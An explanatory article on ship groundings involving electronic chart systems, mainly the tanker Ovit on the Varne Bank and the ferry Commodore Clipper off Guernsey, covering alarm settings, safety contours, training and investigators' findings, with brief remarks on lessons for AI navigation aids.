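# Ship groundings involving electronic charts (ECDIS), and what they teach about relying on AI navigation aids

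## What is an ECDIS, and how is it meant to keep a ship off the ground?

An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) is an approved computer chart that shows a ship's position in real time and can replace paper charts. Most large merchant ships on international voyages now carry one. It checks a planned route for charted dangers and, during the voyage, sounds an alarm when the ship is about to enter shallow water or has strayed from its route. Ships with an ECDIS have still run onto charted banks and rocks. British and German investigators, among others, have reported on a series of such accidents since 2008.

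A navigation aid can contribute to an accident either because the crew doesn't use it when it is right or because they believe it when it is wrong. This distinction matters for both ECDIS and AI navigation aids, meaning software that uses machine learning or automated planning to detect vessels, warn of collision, recommend manoeuvres or propose routes to a bridge crew.

### The people and instruments on the bridge

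The master commands the ship, and the deck officers take turns as officer of the watch, the officer in charge of navigation on the bridge. On the chemical tanker *Ovit*, which grounded in the Dover Strait in 2013, three officers split the day into four-hour watches, according to the *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The report also sets out the international watchkeeping rules. Under those rules, the officer of the watch navigates the ship under the master's general direction, with particular concern for avoiding collision and stranding. An officer taking over a watch must confirm the ship's position, course and speed and note the dangers to expect in the hours ahead. A lookout watches the sea and may not have other duties that interfere with this.

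Before the ship sails, an officer (commonly the second officer) draws up a passage plan, which sets out the route from berth to berth with its hazards and limits. The master must approve the plan. On an ECDIS, the route is a series of waypoints joined by straight or curved legs.

Several instruments help the officer follow the plan. An autopilot holds the heading the officer sets. Radar shows coastlines, buoys and other vessels, and can track a vessel to predict how near it will pass. A satellite receiver, usually GPS, gives the ship's position. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives the name, position and course that other ships broadcast. An echo sounder measures the depth of the water beneath the ship and can sound an alarm at a chosen depth. A watch alarm alerts other crew if the officer stops responding, for example after falling asleep.

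An ECDIS compares the ship's satellite position with depths that surveyors recorded, perhaps decades earlier, rather than measuring depth itself. This lets it warn of a bank several miles ahead, which an echo sounder cannot do, but its warnings are only as reliable as the position and the survey. *ECDIS Passage Planning and Watchkeeping*, a current handbook, therefore tells officers to check the satellite position regularly by another method, such as radar ranges or visual bearings.

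### How the chart picture comes about

An ECDIS uses electronic navigational charts (ENCs), which national hydrographic offices issue in cells made for different scales. The Dover Strait has a general cell at 1:350,000, where one centimetre represents 3.5 kilometres, and a coastal cell at 1:45,000, where one centimetre represents 450 metres. Navigators call 1:45,000 the larger scale because objects appear larger on it. MAIB considered the general cell useful only for planning in coastal waters. Zooming in on the general cell will not show details that only the coastal cell contains.

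Zooming out also removes detail. Most objects in a cell carry a value called SCAMIN, for "scale minimum", and an object disappears when the display scale is smaller than that value. This keeps the screen readable and quick to redraw, but the insurer The Standard Club warned in its bulletin *ECDIS assisted grounding* (2015) that it can also hide a danger. Soundings, the individual depth figures on a chart, usually disappear first, and Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues showed in *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS* that these can include depths too shallow for the ship. *The use of ECDIS Alarms*, a bulletin from the insurer West P&I, describes a cargo ship of 4,000 gross tonnage whose officers looked over a changed route at 1:100,000 and thought it clear. The ship then grounded on a sandbank. At 1:50,000, the same chart shows far more detail around it.

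The user can also switch whole categories of information on and off. *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), from the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO), puts the coastline and the chosen safety contour in a "display base" that the user cannot remove, and buoys and fairways in a "standard display". Soundings are in neither and appear only on demand. Hydrographic offices grade the reliability of the survey from A1 down to D, with U for unassessed, but the user has to select a separate layer to see the grade.

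The officer decides much of what an ECDIS shows, whereas cartographers largely decided what a paper chart showed. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by Danish and British accident investigators, traces several problems to this difference. Each of the safeguards below also depends on a value that somebody on board has chosen, or on a default that nobody has changed.

### Safety contour and safety depth

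The safety contour is the depth line that the ECDIS treats as the boundary between safe and unsafe water. The user enters a depth in metres, and the ECDIS draws the contour more thickly than the other depth lines and colours the water differently on either side.

To choose the safety contour's value, an officer starts with the ship's draught, the depth of its lowest point below the surface. The officer then adds squat, the extra sinking of a moving ship in shallow water, and the company's required under-keel clearance, the depth of water that must remain between hull and seabed. Pipchenko and colleagues also include allowances for survey error, water density, waves, heel and tide. In the industry guidance they compiled, the safety contour equals the resulting figure.

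However, an ENC contains only certain contours, and if the chosen one is missing, the ECDIS uses the next deeper one. For example, if an officer enters 15 metres and the cell has contours every 10 metres, the ECDIS uses 20 metres. This rule is cautious, but it means that all the water between 15 and 20 metres, which the officer had judged deep enough, appears unsafe and sets off the alarm. Voyage planners in the DMAIB study said their most common difficulty was this inability to mark out the water that was really safe.

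If no one enters a value, the safety contour defaults to 30 metres, which makes the colouring almost useless in a shallow sea. West P&I describes a container ship of 90,000 gross tonnage whose display, on its night setting with a 30-metre contour, showed almost the whole westbound traffic lane in shades of dark blue, so the officer could hardly tell the sandbank from the channel. Setting the contour too shallow is worse. The bulk carrier *CSL Thames* had a draught of 10.6 metres and a safety contour of 10 metres, so the water at the contour, before any allowance for tide, was too shallow for the ship to float.

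Under the 2006 performance standard, which governs most sets now at sea, an ECDIS must also give an alarm if the ship will cross the safety contour within a time the user sets. The officer should hear a sound and see the reason on the screen. On the Maris 900, the model aboard the *Ovit*, pressing "acknowledge" stops the sound. The message stays on the screen as long as the condition lasts, but the same alarm does not sound again.

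Safety depth is a separate setting for individual soundings. If soundings are switched on, the ECDIS shows in bold every one that is equal to or shallower than the chosen depth. This partly makes up for widely spaced contours. With a safety depth of 15 metres, an officer unsure of the water between the 10- and 20-metre contours can see a 17 in ordinary type and a 12 in bold, and steer accordingly. The Maris 900 also uses the safety depth to sound a grounding alarm when the depth at the ship's own position is less than the value set. The ship is already over the shallow water by then, so advance warning has to come from another source.

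### The guard zone

It comes from the guard zone, the area ahead of the ship that the ECDIS searches continuously for dangers. On the Maris 900 the user sets a time and an angle. The angle opens a cone across the bow and the time, multiplied by speed, gives its length:

reach = speed × time = 12 knots × (5 ÷ 60) hours = 1 nautical mile.

A knot is one nautical mile an hour. With an angle of 50 degrees, the cone spreads 25 degrees to each side and is about 0.85 nautical miles across at its far corners. If the ship speeds up to 18 knots, the cone's reach grows to 1.5 nautical miles, but the warning time for a danger dead ahead stays at five minutes.

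The alarm sounds when the zone touches the safety contour. A longer zone gives more time to act, but in a narrow channel it nearly always touches something. The guidance that Pipchenko and colleagues collected therefore varies the length from 6 minutes when approaching harbour to 12 along a coast and 18 in the open sea. At 12 knots, that is 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 nautical miles.

Some ECDIS sets give no contour alarm unless a guard zone is active. The cargo ship officers who misread their route at 1:100,000 had set a safety contour of 30 metres, but the alarm stayed silent because they had never activated the "watch vector", their ECDIS maker's name for the guard zone. Other makers call it a "safety frame" or "lookahead". A ferry's third officer told the DMAIB researchers that he had searched his manual for "guard zone" without success, because the manual used "lookahead". MAIB counted over 30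 manufacturers in 2014, each with its own interface.

### Cross-track alarm and route check

The cross-track distance is how far the ship may stray to either side of its planned route. The user sets it, ideally separately for each leg, and many systems show it as two lines parallel to the route. The ECDIS gives an alarm when the satellite position moves beyond this distance. Commonly recommended distances range from little more than the ship's breadth in a harbour approach to 2 nautical miles in the open sea.

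The cross-track alarm concerns only the route, so if the route crosses a sandbank, a ship that follows it exactly will ground without setting off the alarm. MAIB pointed out that the alarm is only effective when somebody has planned a safe route.

The route check is meant to catch an unsafe plan before the ship sails. The ECDIS searches the whole planned route, out to a cross-track distance that the user sets on both sides, and lists the charted dangers in that band, such as a wreck close to the route or a crossing of the safety contour. The officer then reads the list before departure. On the Maris 900, the check page opens automatically when the user activates a new route. The list can be very long, and The Standard Club advised officers to learn how their own brand of ECDIS presents it. A band wider than the channel fills the list with hazards the ship will never approach, while a band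 that is too narrow misses dangers the ship might reach when it gives way to traffic.

The Standard Club treated the automatic route check as the second of three safeguards. The first is a visual check of the whole route, with the master present, on the largest-scale chart at the scale for which it was compiled. The third is the guard zone, which is meant to catch anything the first two miss. The automatic check and the guard zone normally use the same safety contour, so a bad value for that contour can weaken both.

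### The over-zoom warning

The overscale warning depends only on the display scale the user sets. If an officer enlarges a 1:350,000 cell to 1:150,000, it looks like a more detailed chart but contains no more information. The ECDIS then draws a pattern of bars across it, which mariners call "jail bars". A related notice appears when the ECDIS holds a larger-scale cell for the ship's position than the one on display. Some sets also have an "auto-load" option that opens the best cell automatically.

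Neither warning makes a sound, because the standards class scale warnings as indications, which are only visible, rather than alarms, which the 2006 text required to be audible. That text required alarms for five events: crossing the safety contour, deviating from the route, failure of the positioning system, approaching a critical point, and a mismatch between the coordinate systems of the chart and the satellite receiver. The warning that a route under construction crosses the safety contour is also only an indication. An officer who does not look at the screen, or who no longer notices the bars, will miss these warnings.

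The current IMO standard, which becomes the norm for new installations in 2029, includes one protection against a badly chosen display. It requires the ECDIS to base its safety-contour alerts on the largest-scale data it holds for the area, whatever chart is on the screen. A bank missing from the screen should therefore still set off the alarm, if the system holds the larger-scale chart and the alarm is working.

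### Which ships must carry it

The IMO decided in 2009 to make ECDIS compulsory and phased the requirement in from 2012 to 2018. It applied first to new passenger ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and new tankers of 3,000 or more, in July 2012. New cargo ships followed in 2013 and 2014. Existing ships had until their first survey after a date that depended on their type and size. The last of these dates, in July 2018, was for cargo ships of 10,000 to 20,000 gross tonnage. The requirement does not cover existing cargo ships below 10,000.

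A ship may use an ECDIS in place of paper charts only if it has an approved set, up-to-date official ENCs, officers with the right certificates, and an independent backup, which can be a second ECDIS or a folio of paper charts.

### "ECDIS-assisted grounding"

Mariners wryly call the accidents that followed "ECDIS-assisted groundings". The term was in print by May 2009, as the title of Nautical Institute's *ECDIS-assisted grounding* (2009), which summarised MAIB's findings on the *CFL Performer*, the cargo ship with the unset watch vector. The ship had run onto Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, the year before. It is unclear who coined the term. It spread to insurers and the trade press, and The Maritime Executive's *ECDIS Assisted Grounding Investigated* (2014) used it for the *Ovit*. Mondaq's *A series of digital navigation articles*, written by maritime lawyers, explains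 that people usually use the term when a failure to use the ECDIS properly was one of the causes.

That definition is broad. For the *CFL Performer* alone, the Nautical Institute listed untrained officers, a route that nobody had adequately checked, unused safeguards, a display that hid the shallows, and an officer who relied too much on the screen. The Standard Club used the phrase as the heading for a case in which the ship's official means of navigation was paper, and its electronic set, running on unofficial charts, did not legally count as an ECDIS. Sagen (2015), in *ECDIS and the ISM Code*, stretched it to the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, whose crew was using electronic charts, paper charts and manual steering. So the label is evidence that an electronic chart was on the bridge and that somebody thinks it mattered. Only the investigation of the particular ship can settle whether the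 crew ignored a correct warning, never switched the warning on, or trusted a misleading picture.

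## How did the Ovit run onto a charted sandbank?

On 18 September 2013 the *Ovit* grounded on the Varne Bank, a charted sandbank in the Dover Strait with lit buoys on its eastern and western sides. The tanker was 117 metres long, had a draught of 7.9 metres and was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi, Italy. It floated off on the rising tide after just under three hours, with damage to its hull coating but no injuries or pollution. Visibility was good, and the ship was close to its planned route, which crossed the bank.

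International rules did not yet require a tanker of the *Ovit*'s age to have an ECDIS, but the ship had two ECDIS terminals and no paper charts.

### A plan that nobody checked

The second officer was the ship's navigator, but he was expecting to go home and the third officer was likely to replace him, so the master told the third officer to plan the voyage. The third officer was on his first contract since qualifying. On 15 September, with the ship at anchor off Rotterdam, he planned a route of about 2,750 nautical miles with 47 waypoints. The master gave him no guidance, and the third officer did not refer to earlier plans, although the *Ovit* had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months.

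He checked his own work by scrolling along the route and zooming in on each leg. MAIB considered this method too basic to reveal every danger on the passage, but thought a careful look would still have revealed the Varne Bank. He ticked "no" beside "Are there any routing hazards?" on the company's planning checklist. A separate checklist for ships with an ECDIS was left blank.

Three officers senior to the one who made the mistake could have caught it. The second officer did not supervise the work. He was demotivated after a cancelled crew change in Hamburg kept him on board. The master did not look at the route before departure, and the officers held no briefing. The chief officer did not check the route for dangers when he took over the watch, although the watchkeeping rules required it.

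The ECDIS route check detected the danger. When MAIB's inspectors opened the route-check page after the accident, they found a long list of possible hazards, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank, and a line at the top marking the route as unsafe. But the words "no alarms" appeared at the bottom left of the page, referring to the data entering the system rather than to the route. When the inspectors showed the deck officers the page, the officers took "no alarms" to mean that the route had no hazards.

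It is unclear whether this misreading contributed to the accident. Somebody activated the route on 16 September, which should have opened the page, so an officer probably had it on the screen at least once. But the officers gave their interpretation after the accident, and MAIB concluded only that nobody had properly checked the route with this function. The third officer may have read the wrong line or closed the page without reading it.

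### From the watch change to the grounding

The chief officer took over as officer of the watch at 0230 (all times are UTC, two hours behind ship's time). He was 27 and on his first contract in that rank. A deck cadet joined him as lookout. The ship was on autopilot, making 12 to 13 knots. The chief officer set the ECDIS to show roughly the same area as the radar beside it, which was on its 12-mile range, and sat in a chair facing both screens.

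At 0251 the ship crossed its 30-metre safety contour without incident, because it needed far less than 30 metres of water. At about 0300 the autopilot heading changed to 225 degrees (south-west).

Dover Coastguard had the next chance to prevent the accident. It runs the Channel Navigation Information Service, which follows shipping in the strait by radar and AIS and has an alert zone around the Varne Bank. When a ship's projected track for the next six minutes enters the zone, an alarm sounds in the operations room and the ship's symbol turns red and flashes. The operator should then find out what the crew intend to do and, if the ship is at risk of grounding, warn them by radio.

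The alarm sounded for the *Ovit* at 0411, 23 minutes before the grounding. The operator was talking to another vessel by radio and selected "authorise", an option meant for ships that can safely cross the bank. This silenced the alarm, turned the symbol black again and prevented any further alarm for that ship. Selecting "acknowledge" instead would have left the symbol flashing, and the alarm would have sounded again when the ship itself entered the zone about six minutes later.

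The operator was an unqualified trainee. Both fully qualified members of the watch were on a meal break, and the watch manager had left nobody in charge. The coastguard had circulated the alarm procedure by email in April but had not added it to its written instructions, and operator training did not specifically cover the system. MAIB concluded that a clear radio warning at 0411 would have had a good chance of reaching the officer or the lookout in time.

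At 0417 the *Ovit* passed close to the Varne Light Float, a floating navigation light, and crossed the 30-metre contour again. At 0427 it passed over a charted depth of 13 metres, which matched the safety depth on the ECDIS. This should have triggered the grounding alarm, but no alarm sounded on the bridge. The ship began to slow at 0432 and stopped on the bank at 0434.

The chief officer did not realise that the Ovit was aground. When an engineering alarm sounded at 0437, he immediately set both propulsion levers to zero. He telephoned the master, who stayed in his cabin. He also telephoned the second engineer, who reported at 0443 that the starboard propulsion unit was available. The chief officer set it to drive ahead. When the ship did not move, he assumed that the engines were still at fault.

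Dover Coastguard called at 0449 to say that the ship might be on the Varne Bank. The chief officer replied that he had an engine breakdown and, when asked about the under-keel clearance, said it was about 10 metres. At about 0453, 19 minutes after the grounding, he zoomed in on the ECDIS, saw that the ship was in shallow water and understood what had happened. He did not tell the coastguard that the ship might have grounded until 0507.

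### The settings

MAIB's inspectors examined the ECDIS while the ship was in Dover. They found these settings:

| Setting | On the *Ovit* | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | 30 m, the factory default | Much of the water that was deep enough for the ship appeared unsafe |
| Safety depth | 13 m | The grounding alarm could start only when the ship was already over shallow water |
| Cross-track distance | 0.00 nautical miles | Any deviation from the route, however small, triggered an alarm |
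| Guard zone | 50 degrees, 15 minutes | The zone reached 3 nautical miles ahead at 12 knots |
| "Display and highlight dangers" | "Never" | This almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm |
| Chart in use | 1:350,000 | Detail needed for coastal navigation was missing |
| Automatic chart loading | Off | The 1:45,000 chart on board did not replace the general one |

The company's own instructions would have produced a better safety contour. They contained a formula:

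(draught + squat) × 1.5 = (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres.

On this chart, that value would have selected the 20-metre contour. MAIB compared the two displays and found that the 20-metre setting showed the safe water much more clearly. With the 30-metre setting, the ECDIS did not distinguish the harmless crossing at 0251 from the crossing at 0417 that led onto the bank. MAIB thought the officers had probably become used to ignoring such crossings.

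The 20-metre contour would also have allowed a useful alarm. The ship must have reached that depth between 0417, when it crossed the 30-metre contour, and 0427, when it crossed the 13-metre sounding. A working alarm with a 15-minute guard zone should therefore have sounded by about 0412, or 22 minutes before the grounding.

The cross-track distance had the opposite problem: it was set to zero, and no ship can hold a line exactly, so it produced constant alarms. The system log contained numerous warnings that the *Ovit* was outside its limits. The ship was 202 metres to the left of its planned track when it grounded. A sensible limit would have stopped the false alarms but would not have prevented the accident, since the planned track was also unsafe.

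The choice of chart made the bank harder to see. The chief officer matched the ECDIS to the radar, which enlarged a 1:350,000 chart to 1:151,712, more than twice the scale it was compiled for. The overscale warning's "jail bars" covered the display throughout, but he did not recognise what they meant and did not load the better chart.

### Why the alarm was silent

The ECDIS alarms were silent because the output port that carries alarm signals to the display's speaker was not configured correctly. The installer had certified in April 2011 that all configuration was complete, and MAIB found the other settings from that date to be correct. MAIB thought the audible alarm might never have worked on board, or that somebody might have tampered with the port later.

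MAIB's summary page, *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014), states that the alarm "was disabled". That wording suggests a deliberate act, which the full investigation did not establish. The investigators found that the deck officers had used the ECDIS without sound for a considerable time. The officers knew of the defect and had not reported it, although company instructions required them to keep both visual and audible alarms on.

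Even a working speaker might not have alerted the crew. The safety contour alarm should also have appeared as a message on the screen, but a photograph taken at 0602, with the ship still aground, shows only the cross-track and grounding alarms active. MAIB was almost certain that the "never" setting had disabled the contour alarm. An officer choosing that setting would have had little reason to expect this, because it was supposed to control only whether the chart highlighted dangers.

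The safety depth may have been a further cause. In tests for MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), which concerned a ship with the same ECDIS model, the contour alarm worked only if the safety depth was at least as deep as the safety contour. On the *Ovit*, the safety depth was 13 metres and the safety contour was 30 metres. If its software behaved the same way, these settings alone would have suppressed the alarm.

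According to MAIB's *Annual Report 2014* (2015), the manufacturer, Marine Information Systems, disagreed that its design was at fault. It maintained that the ECDIS met international standards and that the alarm had failed because of inadequate installation. MAIB accepted this and closed its recommendation. Poor installation explains the missing sound well, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing on-screen message, which MAIB had earlier traced to an option that any user could select.

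### What the officers could see

MAIB reconstructed the passage in a simulator, with help from Warsash Maritime Academy, to find out what had been visible from the bridge. The team used the ship's waypoints, its handling characteristics, the weather and the positions from its voyage data recorder. They ran two ECDIS sets, one with the *Ovit*'s settings and one with the best display available. Neither was a Maris, the make used on the *Ovit*, so the exercise is better evidence of what the officers could have seen, and when, than of how their own alarms behaved.

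In the simulator, the Varne Light Float came into view at just over 10 nautical miles. The buoys on either side of the bank appeared at 5 nautical miles, which at 12 knots is 25 minutes before the grounding. These were cardinal buoys, whose markings and light rhythms show which side is safe to pass. An officer who identified them would have had ample time to find the error in the plan and turn away.

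On the night of the grounding, the cadet saw flashing white lights ahead through his binoculars, but he did not identify them or mention them to the chief officer. MAIB doubted that telling the chief officer would have helped, because he either was not looking out of the window or was not comparing what he saw with his instruments.

The screen in front of him correctly showed the ship's position and planned track. It also showed the jail bars, the cross-track message and, by the time of the photograph, the grounding alert. If the settings and chart had been those called for by the company's instructions and ordinary practice, it could have shown the 20-metre contour and the detail around the bank, and given an audible warning well before the ship got there. The echo sounder also gave the depth of water, but nobody had set an alarm depth on it.

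The chief officer used the ECDIS only to check whether the ship was on its track. He relied on it too much in that respect, because he treated the line as evidence of safe water when it was only a copy of the third officer's plan. But most of what went wrong came from failing to use the ECDIS. It had the information that would have saved the ship, but the officers had not read it, had not displayed it or had accepted having no audible alarm. The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015) uses that title instead of the usual "ECDIS-assisted grounding" because the crew had used the equipment so poorly.

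That label slightly understates the equipment's role. The "no alarms" wording and the effect of the "never" setting could mislead even a user who looked, and MAIB's chief inspector criticised ECDIS sets that could meet the regulations with key safety features disabled.

### Training and inspections

All the deck officers had taken a general ECDIS course and a further course on the Maris 900, so they formally met the international requirements. STT Marine Electronics in Istanbul, which had installed the *Ovit*'s ECDIS, taught the Maris course. MAIB concluded that the training had been ineffective, insufficient or both. The master, for example, found it embarrassing to ask questions in front of the junior officers in his class, and he learned little. The *Ovit* was his first ship with ECDIS as the primary means of navigation, and he depended on junior officers to operate the system.

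The ship had also been through four inspections in the thirteen months before the accident:

- In August 2012 the operator, Ayder Tankers, carried out an internal audit. It rated passage planning "okay" and recorded that the officers were familiar with the ECDIS.
- In November 2012 an inspection for Malta, where the ship was registered, found that the deck officers had no certificates for their particular type of ECDIS.
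- In July 2013 the American Bureau of Shipping carried out the annual survey of safety equipment and identified no problem with the navigation equipment.
- On 8 September 2013, ten days before the grounding, an inspector visited under a tanker industry scheme. He or she noted an out-of-date pilot book and a faulty compass repeater, but commented that the passage plan was well prepared.

The inspectors had less chance to notice the crew's failings than these results suggest. The two inspections of 2012 took place before the officers of September 2013 had joined. The July survey covered the equipment rather than the officers' competence, and the second officer was still the navigator at the September inspection. Missing the silent alarm is harder to excuse. If the alarm had never worked, all four inspections missed the fault. Even if somebody had tampered with it, the officers had lived with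 the fault for a considerable time, so the alarm was probably already defective by the September inspection at least. MAIB pointed out that many inspectors had no background in navigation and that those who did might have no ECDIS training. After the grounding, a British port inspector detained the ship until an engineer had repaired the alarm.

### What became of the recommendations

MAIB made six recommendations. The one aimed most directly at the silent alarm asked the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency to propose yearly performance checks of every ECDIS used as the primary means of navigation. MAIB's *Annual Report 2015* records that the agency refused because the annual survey for a ship's safety certificate already covered the equipment. But the *Ovit* had passed such a survey nine weeks before the accident, which weakens that argument.

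Other changes went ahead. Dover Coastguard added the Varne alarm procedure to its written instructions, allowed only watch managers to "authorise" a ship across the bank, and required a qualified operator to sit beside any trainee who had not completed the basic course. Ayder Tankers hired an outside company to audit navigation on its ships. The *Ovit*'s ECDIS logbook had been switched off, and investigators could recover only one position, from 0412. Because of this, Marine Information Systems changed its software so that the logbook always records. By April 2017, two industry bodies had produced ECDIS questions for inspectors, according to MAIB's *Annual Report 2016*.

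MAIB had also wanted a special inspection campaign to test how well navigators knew their ECDIS. The Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities that coordinates inspections of foreign ships in port, held a wider campaign on navigation safety from September to November 2017. Its *Report of the 2017 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Safety of Navigation* (2021) states that officers failed to show that they knew the ECDIS in 70 of the 2,485 inspections where the question applied, or 2.8 percent. The authorities considered the campaign's overall results satisfactory.

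That figure may reflect the inspections as much as the officers. Familiarity was one yes-or-no question among eleven. Ayder's auditor had given the *Ovit*'s earlier officers a "yes" in 2012, a little over two months before the Maltese inspection found that the ship's deck officers lacked certificates for their own system. Inspectors now have dedicated guidance in Paris MoU's *Guidelines on ECDIS* (2025).

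## Why did the Commodore Clipper hit a rock her master knew was there?

On 14 July 2014, in daylight and good visibility, the passenger and vehicle ferry *Commodore Clipper* struck a charted granite shoal at 18 knots in the approaches to St Peter Port, Guernsey. Four people were on the bridge, including the master, who had regularly commanded the ship since it entered service in 1999. He knew that the shoal was there and that the tide was low. He had worked out in his head that there was enough water to pass over it, but he had not allowed for squat.

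The ferry was 129.5 metres long, had a draught of 5.0 metres and was carrying 31 passengers and 39 crew from Portsmouth. Nobody was hurt, but the rock gouged the hull along about two-thirds of its length. The ship was out of service for a month, according to the BBC's *Commodore Clipper grounding*.

The officers of the *Ovit* had followed an unsafe route over a bank they hadn't noticed. The *Commodore Clipper* had a safe route but strayed about 100 yards from it.

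### A channel steered by eye

The ferry was in the Little Russel, a channel between Guernsey and the island of Herm. MAIB's *The grounding and flooding of the ro-ro ferry Commodore Clipper* (2015) describes the channel as mainly granite, with steep rocky shoals. Ships coming from the north can instead use the Big Russel, on the other side of Herm. It is wider and deeper but adds 4 nautical miles to the trip, or about 13 minutes at the ferry's speed.

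Officers navigate the Little Russel mainly by eye. Two marks at St Peter Port, one higher than the other, line up when a ship is on a bearing of 220 degrees (roughly south-west). This line, called a transit, passes just west of the Roustel, a rocky shoal with a beacon on it. If the marks move apart, the officer can see at once that the ship has left the line and on which side. The marks don't show how much safe water lies beside the line, because that depends on the tide.

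The tide that day was extreme, with low water of 0.8 metres at 1509 local time and high water of 9.9 metres at 2105. The tidal stream was also running at 2 to 3 knots towards the south-south-east, because slack water around Guernsey does not coincide with low water.

The master had selected "Route 06" from the routes stored in the ECDIS. The ship's manager, Condor Marine Services, had certified the route as safe at all states of the tide. The officer of the watch kept the tidal data up to date on a board by the chart table, but nobody used the figures to work out where the ship could safely go or to adjust the ECDIS.

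MAIB attributed this partly to repetition. The master had been licensed to pilot ships into St Peter Port since 1991, and he may not have thought a passage he made so often needed planning. The crew had also grown used to leaving the approved route. A year of AIS data showed that the ferry routinely passed east of a rock called Grune au Rouge, although the route ran west of it. Software that learned routes from the ship's past tracks would have learned this deviation too.

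### The last few minutes

The master took over the navigation just before 1500 and sat in the starboard chair, beside the ECDIS. The ship was then about 200 yards to the right of the transit. At 1510 he ordered a small turn to the left to bring it onto the transit. The ship crossed the transit at 1512 and kept moving left, because the tidal stream was pushing it that way.

He ordered a heading of 220 degrees and then three corrections of 2 degrees each. MAIB compared the headings with the ship's actual course over the ground:

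| Time | Heading | Course over the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1513:40 | 222° | 218° |
| 1514:06 | 224° | 220° |
| 1514:36 | 226° | 222° |

The ship needed a course over the ground of more than 220 degrees to get back to a line running at 220 degrees, but achieved this only a minute before the grounding. The ECDIS screen beside the master displayed the course over the ground, so he could have seen the effect of the stream there.

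All three officers were paying attention to the ship's position. The chief officer got up to judge it from the centre of the bridge, and the officer of the watch went out to the port side to watch the Roustel beacon go by. They could see that the ship was to the left of the line, but they did not know that the safe water on that side was only about 50 yards wide. The master had not briefed them on his intentions, though the ship's procedures required a briefing before arrival, and this made it harder for them to challenge him.

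At 1515:36 a loud shudder ran through the ship for nine seconds.

### The depth sums

Charts give depths below a fixed reference level, chart datum, which is close to the level of the lowest tides. To find the real depth at a given moment, an officer adds the height of the tide. The chart showed 5.2 metres over the shoal, and the company required at least 1.0 metre of under-keel clearance. The master took the tide as about 1.0 metre and reasoned as follows:

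water needed = 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0 metres

water available = 5.2 + 1.0 = 6.2 metres.

This left 20 centimetres to spare, but only for a ship that was hardly moving. A poster in the wheelhouse gave a squat of 1.18 metres at 12 knots in about 10 metres of water. The company's manual also contained a formula that included squat:

safety depth = draught + squat + minimum under-keel clearance − height of tide

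= 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 6.3 metres.

The ship should therefore have avoided every charted depth of 6.3 metres or less, including the shoal.

The calculation also needed to allow for errors in the survey. The soundings dated from the 1960s and had a grade of B on the electronic chart, which means that at these depths they could be wrong by up to 1.2 metres either way. Adding that error raises the minimum safe charted depth to 7.5 metres.

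A survey in March 2014 had in fact found only 4.6 metres over the shoal. The UK Hydrographic Office had received the new data about two weeks before the accident and was still processing it. The table sets the different estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Water needed | Water over the shoal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master's | 6.0 m | 6.2 m | +0.2 m |
| With squat and the exact tide | 7.2 m | 6.1 m | −1.1 m |
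| With survey error as well | 7.2 m | 4.9 m | −2.3 m |
| Needed just to avoid contact, at the surveyed depth | 6.2 m | 5.5 m | −0.7 m |

The chart's error made the impact worse but did not cause it. With 1.2 metres of squat, the ship needed 6.2 metres of water to avoid touching the rock, and it would have had only 6.1 even if the rock had been as deep as charted. Without squat, the ship would have cleared the rock at its actual depth by half a metre.

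If anything, these figures understate the depth the ferry needed. The 1.2 metres of squat comes from a poster value for 12 knots, but the ferry was making 18. A consultant hired by the company after the accident estimated the squat at 1.46 metres, which raises the safety depth to about 6.6 metres, or 7.8 with the survey error.

The master and his officers knew about squat and regularly allowed for shallow water near Portsmouth. The seabed there is mud and sand that shelves gently, so the hull begins to vibrate well before the water becomes dangerous, and the crew took the vibration as a cue to slow down. They seem to have depended on this cue to remind them of squat, but in the Little Russel the granite rises too steeply for the vibration to start in time.

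### Why correct settings would not simply have solved it

The ECDIS settings were poor. The safety contour was 5 metres, so the display showed a shoal charted at 5.2 metres as safe water. The guard zone was off. The safety depth was 7 metres, which MAIB considered appropriate, although MAIB's own calculation gives 7.5 metres when the survey error is included.

If an officer had correctly calculated the safety contour and entered 6.3 metres, the ECDIS would have used the chart's next deeper contour, at 10 metres. MAIB found that this would have made the whole Little Russel look impassable. The officer would have had to choose between that contour and the 5-metre one, which hid the danger.

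The same problem exists outside Guernsey. In guidance from Admiralty (2026), the UK Hydrographic Office lists the usual contours as 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 metres and calls the wide spacing a "structural limitation" inherited from paper charts. Some newer charts have contours every metre or half-metre. With one-metre contours, the ECDIS would have selected the 7-metre line for a value of 6.3, and the ferry's officers would have seen a narrow but usable channel.

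They could also have drawn the boundary by hand, using the ECDIS feature for adding a "limiting danger line" at any depth. The officers had learned to do this in training, but nobody on board used it. MAIB thought a line at 6.3 metres would have given the most accurate electronic picture of the safe water, but warned that the method carried significant risk because each line is right for only one height of tide.

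The evening high water shows how quickly such a line would become useless:

5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 9.9 = −2.7 metres.

A negative safety depth means that the ship could have passed over rocks standing up to 2.7 metres above chart datum, before any allowance for survey error. The least safe charted depth would have changed by 9.1 metres in just under six hours, an average of about 1.5 metres an hour. If an officer had drawn the line for one arrival time and then sailed late, it would have been in the wrong place, and if the tide had fallen in the meantime, it would have enclosed too little of the unsafe water. Voyage planners who spoke to DMAIB asked for more closely spaced depth contours and for tidal data that updated the display automatically.

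Switching on the guard zone would have caused a different problem, because its alarm would have gone off on safe passages as well as unsafe ones. The zone extended at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 200 yards) to each side of the ship, but the safe water on the left of the transit was only about 50 yards wide. When MAIB reconstructed the display with the ship exactly on the transit and a 6.3-metre danger line around the shoal, the guard zone still touched the line. Officers who used the channel regularly would have had good reason to disregard the alarm.

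The echo sounder's alarm was useless because its depth was set to zero, but the rock rose so steeply that even a sensible setting would have given little warning.

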